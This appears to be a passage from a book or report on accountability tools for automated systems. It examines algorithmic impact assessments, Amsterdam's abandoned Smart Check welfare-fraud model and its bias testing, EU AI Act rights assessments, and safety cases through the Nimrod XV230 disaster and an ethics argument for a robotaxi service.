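Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, make a different criticism, which would apply even to an honest and careful department. They distinguish harms, which people experience, from impacts, which assessors construct to describe and measure those harms. Organisations tend to choose measures they can understand and manage, and these may differ greatly from what happens to people.

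The Montreal AI Ethics Institute illustrates the argument with face recognition. A company might decide that its system is acceptable if accuracy differs by no more than 10% between, say, young Black women and older white men. An engineer can test that clear target, but it doesn't measure how someone feels when the system repeatedly fails to recognise her, or what she loses if it keeps her from using a service.

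The employment insurance assessment has the same problem. Its evidence about income is an accuracy rate, but the harm is that someone gets less money than she is entitled to while out of work. Errors of five dollars a week and a hundred dollars a week each count as one wrong prediction. The same error may matter much more to a claimant who is behind on her rent than to one with savings.

A defender of the tool could reply that any assessment has to simplify. Officials can't interview everyone whose claim they might get wrong, and a standard questionnaire at least makes every department consider dignity and health when it might otherwise consider only cost. Metcalf and colleagues want measures that stay as close as possible to the harm, and they want the affected people to help choose them. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* develops this into ten components of a good assessment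 process, the last of which is harms and redress. An assessment that predicts harm but offers no way to redress it would be incomplete by that standard.

The 2025 questions address harm more directly than the ones the employment insurance team answered. Departments now have to say which clients will experience the worst effects, whether they consulted those clients and, if not, why. They also have to rate the impact on people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks. The employment insurance team identified this as the worst case but rated it as having little or no impact.

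They still rate it themselves, however, and a rating is a poor substitute for checking what happened. The employment insurance team could learn more from the checks it already makes. Officers could recalculate a random sample of the cases the programme closed, and the department could publish how many claimants lost money, how much, and for how long.

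## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: rights assessment, participation and a pilot

Amsterdam's Smart Check model picked out welfare applications for staff to investigate. The city measured which people the model got wrong, first on past applications and then on new ones, and dropped it because of the results. It gave error figures and several versions of the model to the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the magazine MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their joint account appears in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the statistics behind it. Such openness is rare, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are comparatively few independent evaluations of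 AI systems that governments have put to use.

### What the city wanted

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit without warning. The applicant may also have to wait longer for money. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, told the reporters that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

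The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find real problems in a larger share of them. It projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing debt as the main aim, since people who receive too much in benefits have to repay the excess.

Amsterdam began designing the model in 2019, the year the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare-benefit fraud. The authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam therefore chose a model whose predictions people can trace back to the inputs. It used 15 pieces of information, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and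 number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid details such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity. The model scored each application, and those above 0.56 went forward for further review.

### What the city knew before the pilot

*Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's entry in the national register of government algorithms (the Algorithm Register), lists a data protection impact assessment, a human rights assessment called an IAMA, an AI impact assessment, a security scan and an ethical guide. The city also consulted its data protection officer, the consulting firm Deloitte and the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission, an independent advisory body, and all three approved the project.

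The commission approved Smart Check late. Janssen (2025), in *De Commissie Persoonsgegevens Amsterdam*, dates its advice to May 2023. The city says the pilot had started in April, but Lighthouse Reports says the model began checking live applications in June. By May the city had already been working on Smart Check for about four years, and advice that arrives so late is unlikely to stop a project.

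To test for bias, the city first had to decide what a fair model would be. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version:

| Question | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the group did the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| What share of the group did it flag wrongly? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Of people with nothing to investigate, what share did it flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |
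| Of the people it flagged, what share had nothing to investigate? | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures. It treated Dutch applicants worse by the last, because flags against them were more often mistaken. The city chose the second measure, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. That was reasonable, since the measure counts the people harmed.

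But equalising one measure can widen the gap in another, and a city cannot determine by testing which gap matters more. The last row of the table is the second row divided by the first. If the city had brought the share of wrongly flagged people to 15% in both groups without changing how many people the model flagged in total, about 43% of flags against Dutch applicants would have been mistakes, compared with 28% of flags against non-Dutch applicants. As Lighthouse Reports explains, some such trade-off is mathematically unavoidable when the groups differ in how often their applications really need investigating.

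In May 2022 the city ran the first version of the model on about a year of past applications. Staff re-investigated the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

The city also ran the same check on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals. Without this comparison, the city could have rejected a model that was fairer than its caseworkers or adopted one that was less fair.

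To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and it did the reverse among applications that had not. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. The city could reasonably conclude that the model was ready for a trial.

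Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials in writing that balancing the results by nationality would not guarantee fair treatment of, say, migrant women. The model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and Lighthouse Reports found that retraining it to achieve that balance widened the gap. The city missed this because its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children.

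The training data was also a problem. More than half of the 3,400 past investigations it came from were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on data in which problems are common tends to flag too many people where problems are rarer. The city could have anticipated this without testing the model on live applications.

### What only the pilot showed

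The pilot ran from spring to late summer 2023. Çapkurt, a legal scholar at Leiden University and a vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission, describes it in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (2025), drawing on the city's own evaluation. Smart Check assessed 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or 26%. Staff then went through a six-question checklist for each flagged application before deciding whether to pass it on, so not all 408 applicants were investigated. The number of investigations still mostly rose, although the model was meant to reduce it.

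The bias also came back, but reversed:

| Who or what did the flagging | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often | Wrongly flagged women more often |
| First model, past applications | Non-Dutch applicants 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged | Men 14% more likely |
| Corrected model, past applications | Western and non-Western nationals about equal | Men still more likely |
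| Corrected model, pilot | Dutch nationals more likely | Women 22% more likely |

The city could have fixed the excess flags by raising the threshold above 0.56. The reversal was harder to explain, and Lighthouse Reports does not claim to know the cause.

Some of the 22% difference between women and men may have been due to chance, because the pilot was small. Suppose that 200 of the 408 flags were mistakes and that equal numbers of men and women applied. A 22% difference would then mean that about 110 women and 90 men were wrongly flagged. A model with the same error rate for both would still produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about 18% of the time. The true numbers may differ, but a few months of applications were probably too few to tell a moderately biased model from a fair one.

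The sources disagree on whether the model did better than the caseworkers. Çapkurt, citing the evaluation, writes that it selected applications more effectively than the manual process. According to the Pulitzer Center account, it did no better, and Lighthouse Reports found that its success rate had barely changed. The sources also disagree on how the pilot worked. In the Pulitzer Center account, a person reviewed each application alongside the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had nothing to compare it with.

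If Lighthouse Reports is right, this was a serious flaw in the pilot. The city could have let the model score applications in the background while caseworkers kept making the decisions. Investigators could then have checked a sample of the cases on which the two disagreed, plus some that neither had flagged. That would have allowed the city to compare the model with caseworkers directly, and nobody would have faced an investigation because of an experimental model.

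The newsrooms' analysis also has limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the newsrooms' tests itself and returned the totals. The city could not reproduce all its earlier results exactly, though Lighthouse Reports found the differences too small to change the substance of the results.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He and others on the team wanted about another year to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, decided against continuing and announced in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found a heavily biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

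Çapkurt objects to the city's reasoning because nobody can ever rule out bias with certainty. She argues that the city should instead ask how much bias is acceptable. She has a point, since a standard of certainty would also rule out using caseworkers. The city would have done better to set the largest acceptable gap before the pilot, calculate how many applications it would take to detect a gap that size, and apply the same limit to its caseworkers.

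Instead, the city went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called stopping it "a bit like no decision". Still, the pilot exposed a failure that the earlier tests had missed, and the city acted on it before using the model for every applicant.

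The city last edited Smart Check's entry in the public Algorithm Register in September 2025 and marked the model as out of use. But the entry omits the pilot's results and still includes the pre-pilot claims that Smart Check judges applications better than a staff member and treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. Someone at another city who found the entry while planning a similar model could easily conclude that Smart Check had worked.

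### Should such a system exist?

Some objections to Smart Check would have applied even if the model had been unbiased. De Zwart questioned whether a government may use data about people's past behaviour to judge what they will do next. The welfare recipients' council argued that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. At that rate, the pilot's 1,582 applications would have included about 47 fraudulent ones. Even if the model had caught all of them, about 361 of the 408 applications it flagged would have come from people who had committed no fraud.

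The city could answer that it was looking for mistakes as well as fraud, and that an honest mistake can also leave someone in debt. That is a good reason to check applications but a weaker reason to send them to fraud investigators, since a clerk could phone an applicant who had entered her savings in the wrong box.

Test results matter in this dispute, because hardly anyone would defend a model that doubled the number of wrongful investigations, while halving it would strengthen the case for using one. But people who agree on the results can still disagree about whether the savings justify profiling people who need the money to live on. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews algorithms for government ministries, would allow the profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions, while Amnesty International opposes any use of AI by public bodies for such decisions.

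Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, recalled discussing with a colleague what else the city could have done with the money spent on Smart Check, such as hiring more people to talk to residents in person. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Both ideas would serve the aim of keeping people out of debt. A bias test of Smart Check could not show whether either was better, because it covered only Smart Check.

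### What a rights assessment asks

The IAMA (the Dutch initials for "human rights and algorithms impact assessment") does cover whether a system should exist. Researchers at Utrecht University wrote it for the Dutch interior ministry, which published it in 2021. A group that includes managers, lawyers and data specialists discusses why the organisation wants an algorithm, what data and what kind of model it will use, and how staff will act on the results. Finally, the group identifies the fundamental rights at stake and asks how seriously the algorithm would infringe each one, whether it would achieve its purpose, whether a less intrusive method would do, and whether the benefits outweigh the infringement.

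Amsterdam carried out an IAMA for Smart Check, though no general law required one. The city therefore had a procedure for considering the recipients' complaint about proportionality, and it decided to go ahead. Outsiders will find it hard to judge the city's reasoning because the register entry links to the data protection assessment but not to the IAMA. Unlike Canada's questionnaire, an IAMA produces no score that triggers further duties, and it leaves the decision to the organisation that wants the algorithm.

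Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes a fundamental rights impact assessment compulsory for some users of high-risk AI. The duty falls on public bodies, on private organisations that provide public services, and on firms that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Systems that help run critical infrastructure are exempt. Before first using a system, the organisation must describe:

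- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the kinds of people and groups the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The organisation must update the assessment when any of this changes. It sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. Public authorities must also put a summary in an EU database, most of which is public. The preamble suggests involving representatives of the affected groups where appropriate, but Article 27 does not require it.

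This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed that year to postpone the rules for this class of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.

Article 27 never applied to Smart Check, because the city stopped the pilot before the Act existed. The article would probably apply if Amsterdam revived the model after the new date. The Act treats systems as high-risk if they help public authorities decide who is eligible for benefits. It exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but not those that profile people. Çapkurt concludes that Smart Check profiled applicants, as EU data protection law defines the term.

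The assessment might not have changed much, since the city had already considered most of the items on the Article 27 list. Article 27 also deals less directly than the IAMA with whether the project as a whole is justified, and an organisation can start without the regulator approving its assessment. Deman (2026), in a working paper on EU law, argues that the Act is poorly suited to preventing discrimination and leaves a gap in dealing with bias that emerges later. Smart Check's bias against women and Dutch nationals was of this kind. An official who filled in the list in early 2023 would have had test results suggesting that the main problem was solved.

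### Advice without a veto

Dutch law requires municipalities to let welfare recipients advise on policy at an early stage. In Amsterdam they did so through the Participation Council, whose 15 members included recipients and advocates. City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021, about two years after the design work began, and met with the council twice more.

The council's comments led the city to reduce the number of variables in the model and remove some that could introduce bias, including age. But the members still opposed the project itself. In March 2022, two months before the city's first bias test, they wrote that the project affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued", and they stopped taking part. The city rejected this advice and continued the project.

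De Koning doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check, and thought there was "too much emotion" in the group. If he was right, we can infer little from the council's refusal about whether this model was better than others. But the refusal does show that the people Smart Check was meant to help did not want it, which the city could have learned in 2019 by asking them before starting. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council had feared a discriminatory system from the start. She also said it had always considered the existing process discriminatory, so she was not simply defending the caseworkers.

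The city has been less open about this disagreement than about its error figures. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* presents Smart Check as an example of participation and credits the council with "valuable input". It mentions that the city eventually discontinued the algorithm but omits that the council had asked the city to do so more than a year before the pilot.

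Individual applicants could opt out of having Smart Check process their data, which gave them a little more power than the city council. Nobody opted out, but this is poor evidence of consent, since an applicant who needs the money may worry that refusing a fraud check will look suspicious. The elected council had the authority to debate the project, but learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to launch it.

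The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, designed a process that gives affected people a more definite role. *Algorithmic impact assessment: a case study in healthcare* (2022) set it out for developers who want to use medical images from England's National Health Service (NHS) to build or test AI. The developers first list the possible harms and benefits. They then present the project at a workshop, where patients and members of the public question it and suggest other harms. The developers revise the assessment in response, and a data access committee considers it when deciding whether to give them the images. The NHS would then publish the assessment.

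Patients cannot refuse a project under this design, but they speak before the decision is made, and the committee that makes it is separate from the developers and controls something the developers need. In Amsterdam, by contrast, the city itself built Smart Check, planned to use it, and judged whether it was acceptable. The Ada Lovelace Institute's report only describes a proposed process, so it does not show whether committees would turn developers away because of what patients said.

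People also need to understand an assessment to challenge it, and many assessments run to dozens of technical pages. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) present a one-page summary of an AI system's main risks and benefits, which they designed with the help of 12 people in focus groups. They tested it online with 235 people, including AI developers, compliance experts and members of the US public. Each participant read either the card or a full report, then wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. In all three groups, those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails.

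This is good evidence that a short summary helps people argue their case, but it does not show that anyone would listen, because the emails were an exercise and no real project depended on them. A card might have helped IJmker and other city councillors, who had little time to catch up on years of work. It would have helped the Participation Council less, because its members had sat through three meetings and objected to the purpose of the model.

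The elected council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, two months after Groot Wassink announced the end of Smart Check. In its explanatory note, the municipality states that an evaluation had found the arrangement was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). A year later the city set up a replacement with six to twelve members. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the city's executive appoints the members, and nobody who has left the old Participation Council can join. The new council can offer advice without being asked, and the executive must expressly consider any advice that arrives on time, but the council can't stop a project.

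## The Nimrod aircraft: how a safety case works and how one failed

Smart Check's entry in Amsterdam's register lists assessments, but readers have to work out how they add up to a reason for using the model. A safety case has to include that reasoning. The nuclear industry was already using this method in the 1950s. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan with 14 people aboard, about eighteen months after a safety case for the fleet was completed. The disaster was thoroughly investigated.

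### From a claim down to the evidence

A safety case needs an argument that is backed by evidence and explains what that evidence shows. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, which guides the British armed forces, takes this point from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York. For instance, a laboratory certificate for the pill robot's charger doesn't show that the robot is safe until somebody explains which danger the certificate rules out and under what conditions.

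Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which dates from the 1990s, is a standard way to do so. As Porter and colleagues explain, it comes from York and builds on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of informal argument. The main claim goes at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Here is a small, invented part of a safety case for the pill robot, covering only physical injury:

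| Element | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Top goal | The robot is acceptably safe to use in this home |
| Context | A one-storey flat with no pets, whose only resident walks unaided |
| Strategy | Argue separately about each hazard on the team's list |
| Assumption | The list includes every serious hazard |
| Sub-goal 1 | The risk of tripping over the robot is as low as reasonably practicable |
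| Solution 1 | Results of 200 trials in which the robot stopped when someone approached |
| Sub-goal 2 | The risk of a charger fire is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Solution 2 | The laboratory certificate for the charger and battery |

Arrows run from the top goal through the strategy to the sub-goals, and from each sub-goal to its "solution", which is GSN's name for a reference to evidence. A team could instead make the top goal a claim about ethical acceptability. The assumption is the weakest part of this example, because even perfect evidence about trips and fires doesn't cover the risk that the resident leans on the robot to stand up and it rolls away. The diagram can't identify that missing hazard, but it makes the assumption visible to critics.

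Unlike a valid mathematical proof, a safety case gives its top goal only *defeasible* support, meaning that new evidence can overturn it. The pill robot's team might have good grounds in March for thinking the robot is safe, then lose them in April when someone films it failing to stop for a person in dark trousers. Or the resident might get a dog, in which case the trial results would still be accurate but would no longer describe her home.

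An "acceptably safe" system can still carry some risk, but the Ministry of Defence wants risks to life to be both tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In British law, a precaution is reasonably practicable unless the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A £20 strip of lights that stopped people tripping over the robot at night would qualify, while a £50,000 redesign to prevent one bruise every ten years would not. A small risk may therefore fail the ALARP test because the manufacturer skipped a cheap remedy, while a large one may pass because no affordable remedy exists and still be intolerable.

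Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, which killed 167 people, concluded that an operator should use a safety case to demonstrate to itself that its activities are safe, as part of a continuing dialogue with a regulator. Offshore safety case regulations followed in 1992. Officials had traditionally written detailed rules after each accident and had struggled to keep pace with new technology. A safety case makes the people who know the platform think about what could go wrong on it. But it also relies on the operator, which wants to keep the platform running, to argue that the platform is safe.

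### The fire on XV230

Nimrod XV230 had been in service since 1969. On 2 September 2006 it refuelled from a tanker aircraft, and eleven minutes later the crew reported a fire warning in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning. Shortly afterwards, the pilot of another aircraft reported that the Nimrod had exploded.

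An RAF board of inquiry worked out the probable physical cause, and the government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate the wider causes. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and entered a compartment containing a very hot air duct. The danger had built up over two decades, as engineers fitted the duct in about 1969, added a cooling system to it in about 1979, and fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in the air in about 1989.

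Haddon-Cave (2017) calls the loss "a pure technical failure" in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. But if fuel did overflow, no part broke. The Military Aviation Authority points out that the overflow valve and the duct both worked as designed and that the crew operated the aircraft correctly. Engineers who looked only for faulty parts could have missed the danger, just as a safety check of the pill robot could miss a humiliating reminder.

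### Who wrote the safety case, and who checked it

The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to the review's figures quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases. The third was the job of the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, which was responsible for the fleet. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

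BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", with some in both groups. For many of them, it only vaguely recommended further work. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open or unclassified. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), it apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

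An open hazard is a problem only if nobody deals with it. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* requires a team that has evaluated a hazard either to recommend more work or to formally accept the risk and explain why it is ALARP. In a GSN diagram, an open hazard would appear as a sub-goal with no solution beneath it. If the Nimrod's diagram had given each hazard its own sub-goal, two in five would have had no solution, and even a hurried reader might have noticed.

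The project team signed off BAE's reports without reading them carefully. It then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself, including H73, the risk of a fire involving the hot-air duct. BAE had left H73 open and unclassified, and the team rated it "tolerable".

QinetiQ, the independent adviser, was supposed to catch such mistakes. But it sent an inadequately briefed person to the critical handover meeting, asked no intelligent questions, and later signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports.

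The people who flew and repaired the aircraft could have provided one. None of the staff at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, had helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The only computer terminal that gave full access to it was at a BAE site in Chadderton.

### How they missed the fatal hazard

H73 was on the list, so the main failure was in analysing the hazard rather than finding it. (BAE and the project team did overlook the route by which overflowing fuel could reach the duct, although earlier flights had shown that spilled fuel could run back along the fuselage and get inside.) The Military Aviation Authority compares several statements in the safety case with the real aircraft:

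| Statement in the safety case | The aircraft in service |
|---|---|
| The zone has a fire detection and suppression system | It had neither |
| The hot-air duct is in use only while the engines start | Crews used it routinely throughout flights, to supply the cooling system |
| Insulation keeps the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places, and some parts had none |
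| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | By 2006, operational aircraft had a leak every fortnight |

Any Nimrod crew could have corrected the statement about the duct. The leak rate should have looked wrong to anyone, since 114 aircraft would have to fly non-stop for a year to log a million hours. BAE may have meant the rate for a single coupling, of which an aircraft has many. That would narrow the gap, but the Authority still considers the estimate far too optimistic. The claim that there was a fire suppression system, when there was none, may have done the most harm, because a reader who believed it had less reason to worry about the fuel or the heat.

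Haddon-Cave traces the carelessness to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was real evidence, but such records are weaker than they look. By a statistical rule of thumb, an event that has not happened in *n* hours could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. So a fleet with 300,000 hours and no fire of this kind could still have one every 100,000 hours on average. The rule also assumes that conditions stay the same, but the Nimrods were ageing and flying more, over Iraq and Afghanistan. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

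*Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, adds that the project team's leaders were preoccupied with saving money. The ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% in five years. A 1998 report had warned of low staffing and declining experience in the Nimrod force, but the warnings were dismissed in the notes of a meeting about it as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Better diagrams would not have given the team more time or made its superiors listen to such warnings.

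Haddon-Cave nevertheless concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. This is plausible, because the RAF already had facts that contradicted the safety case it received. He called safety cases "invaluable" but wanted the armed forces to write shorter ones themselves, with a major role for front-line staff. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", to remind people that their job was to manage risk rather than assume safety.

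### Does arguing for safety bias the people who do it?

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed the STPA technique, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the method itself is part of the problem because it invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one has already reached. An engineer whose job is to argue that an aircraft is safe will look for signs of safety and may not examine them closely, whereas one whose job is to work out how it could catch fire would start with the fuel and the hot pipe.

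*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) observes that her criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's. He complained that safety cases tend to be self-fulfilling prophecies, because their authors argue that something is safe instead of asking why it might not be.

The errors in the table fit this explanation. Carelessness alone should sometimes make an aircraft look more dangerous than it is, but all four errors made the Nimrod look safer. If each had been equally likely to overstate or understate the danger, the chance of that would have been one in 16. This is only suggestive, because investigators were looking for mistakes that helped cause an accident and would have had little reason to list any that overstated the danger.

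Safety engineers disagree about how serious confirmation bias is in safety cases. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that producing a safety case without it is extremely difficult, or even impossible. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a reply to Leveson on a system-safety mailing list, takes the opposite view. Its author sees no systematic bias and knows companies that present the same case for the same equipment both to civil aviation authorities and under safety-case rules.

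Every applicant wants approval, whatever form the application takes, but some forms leave less room for persuasion. If a rule requires a fire detector in every compartment with fuel lines and hot pipes, an inspector can check that the detector is there. Under a safety-case regime, the applicant may instead argue that a compartment doesn't need one.

### Looking for reasons to doubt

One way to counter the bias is to make the authors search for *defeaters*, facts that would overturn part of their argument. Some defeaters directly contradict a claim, as the rupture on XV227 contradicted any claim that the ducts were under control. Others discredit the evidence, as the fleet's leak records discredited the once-in-a-million estimate. A defeater can also leave the evidence standing but break its link to the claim. For example, insulation does lower a duct's surface temperature, but it doesn't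 protect against the heat where the duct is bare.

The team adds each defeater to the argument and does not rely on the claim until it has answered that defeater. This would have been a good exercise for the Nimrod's three organisations, though a team that is sure of its conclusion can still list a few weak doubts and dismiss them.

Another remedy is to write a separate *confidence argument*. The pill robot's safety argument cites 200 trials in which the robot stopped in time. The confidence argument would give reasons to trust those trials, covering who ran them, whether the lighting was as dim as in the resident's hallway, and whether the testers recorded every failure. Separating the two arguments lets a reviewer judge the evidence without searching through details of how the robot works.

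Some researchers want to express this confidence as a number. Suppose a safety case depends on ten sub-goals and its authors are 95% sure of each. If the sub-goals are independent, they should be only about 60% sure that all ten are true. If they aren't independent, the figure could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. The authors may also be wrong about the 95%, particularly if they all believe the system is safe anyway.

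*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA study, found little evidence that any of these techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. Their proponents usually work through one example that gives a plausible answer rather than run a controlled experiment.

The remaining remedy is to have somebody outside the team attack the argument. Kelly says that this takes different skills from writing a safety case, and that organisations often overlook those skills. Since 2010 the British armed forces have had a separate regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, so that the people who prepare a safety argument don't also declare it acceptable.

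Separation is not enough if the outsider only checks the paperwork. At Lord Cullen's later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector testified that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. A regulator could test its reviewers, and catch any who had not opened the reports, by planting a few false statements in them, such as a reference to a fire extinguisher that does not exist, and correcting them afterwards.

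### Do safety cases make anything safer?

Hardly anyone has studied whether safety cases are worth what they cost. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins looked for such research and called the evidence "poor". All three work at York, where Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) was developed, so they had no obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. They also accept that confirmation bias is a credible objection to safety cases.

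The main study that Habli and colleagues found, by Rinehart and colleagues, identified seven claims about the benefits of assurance cases, such as that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods and make it clearer who is responsible for what. But the study relied on published literature, very little of it systematic, and on interviews in which practitioners described their own experience. Habli and colleagues consider accounts of big projects that used safety cases successfully to be little more than detailed anecdotes.

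Practitioners' opinions are also mixed. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists complaints that there is too little guidance on constructing a good argument and that the method deals badly with uncertainty.

A proper trial of safety cases would be very difficult. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and no manager will pay to develop the same aircraft twice, once with a safety case and once without. Fatal accidents are also too rare for a small trial to detect a difference. Suppose one happens every 100,000 flying hours and safety cases halve the rate. Researchers would have to follow two equal fleets for about nine million flying hours in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and nearly 70 aircraft would crash in that time.

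Comparing accident rates between industries does not solve the problem. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson disputes this in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Even if Leveson is right, the higher rates would not show that safety cases cause accidents. British offshore operators had to adopt safety cases because of a terrible accident, and drilling for oil at sea would be dangerous under any rules.

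The Nimrod is weak evidence too. It shows that people can produce a worthless safety case and be reassured by it, but nobody can investigate an accident that a good safety case prevented. Habli and colleagues think it more useful to ask whether the money spent on a safety case would do more good elsewhere. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* gives the Nimrod as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which people write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. Some of the £400,000 could have paid for engineers from Kinloss to inspect the compartment, and they would have found that it had no fire detector.

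It should be easier to test whether safety cases help reviewers find flaws, because nobody has to wait for a crash. According to Habli and colleagues, research on reviewing has produced detailed procedures, some of which check for known fallacies, but there is very little evaluation of safety-case methods as a whole. An experimenter could give half the reviewers a GSN diagram and the other half an ordinary report of the same material, hide the same errors in both, and count how many each group found. The group with the diagram might not find more. Haddon-Cave has seen GSN charts several yards long, and Kelly, who did much of the early work on the notation, warns that complex, coloured diagrams can dazzle people into overconfidence.

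## A robotaxi service: arguing that a system is ethically acceptable

A safety case for a driverless taxi could show that it seldom hits anyone, but would leave open whether people who never ride in it should have to live with the remaining danger, and what the city owes drivers replaced by such taxis. PRAISE ("principles-based ethics assurance") is a template for an argument that also covers these questions. Porter and colleagues explain it using an imaginary robotaxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to places within a five-mile-wide area.

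The argument's main claim is that using the taxis for this purpose in this area will be ethically acceptable. Porter and colleagues draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation. A company that writes such an argument wants to launch its service, so the argument is as open to confirmation bias as any safety case.

### What the team has to show

The template has five modules. Four are based on principles familiar from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding unjustified harm, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. The fifth, transparency, supports the others.

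In the benefit module, the team lists the groups that gain from the taxis and shows what each group gains, how likely the gain is and how much it matters to them. Passengers might get cheaper travel, for example, and residents cleaner air. The likelihoods need evidence. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". The team may also have to ask people how much a benefit matters to them, and somebody has to keep checking that the benefits last.

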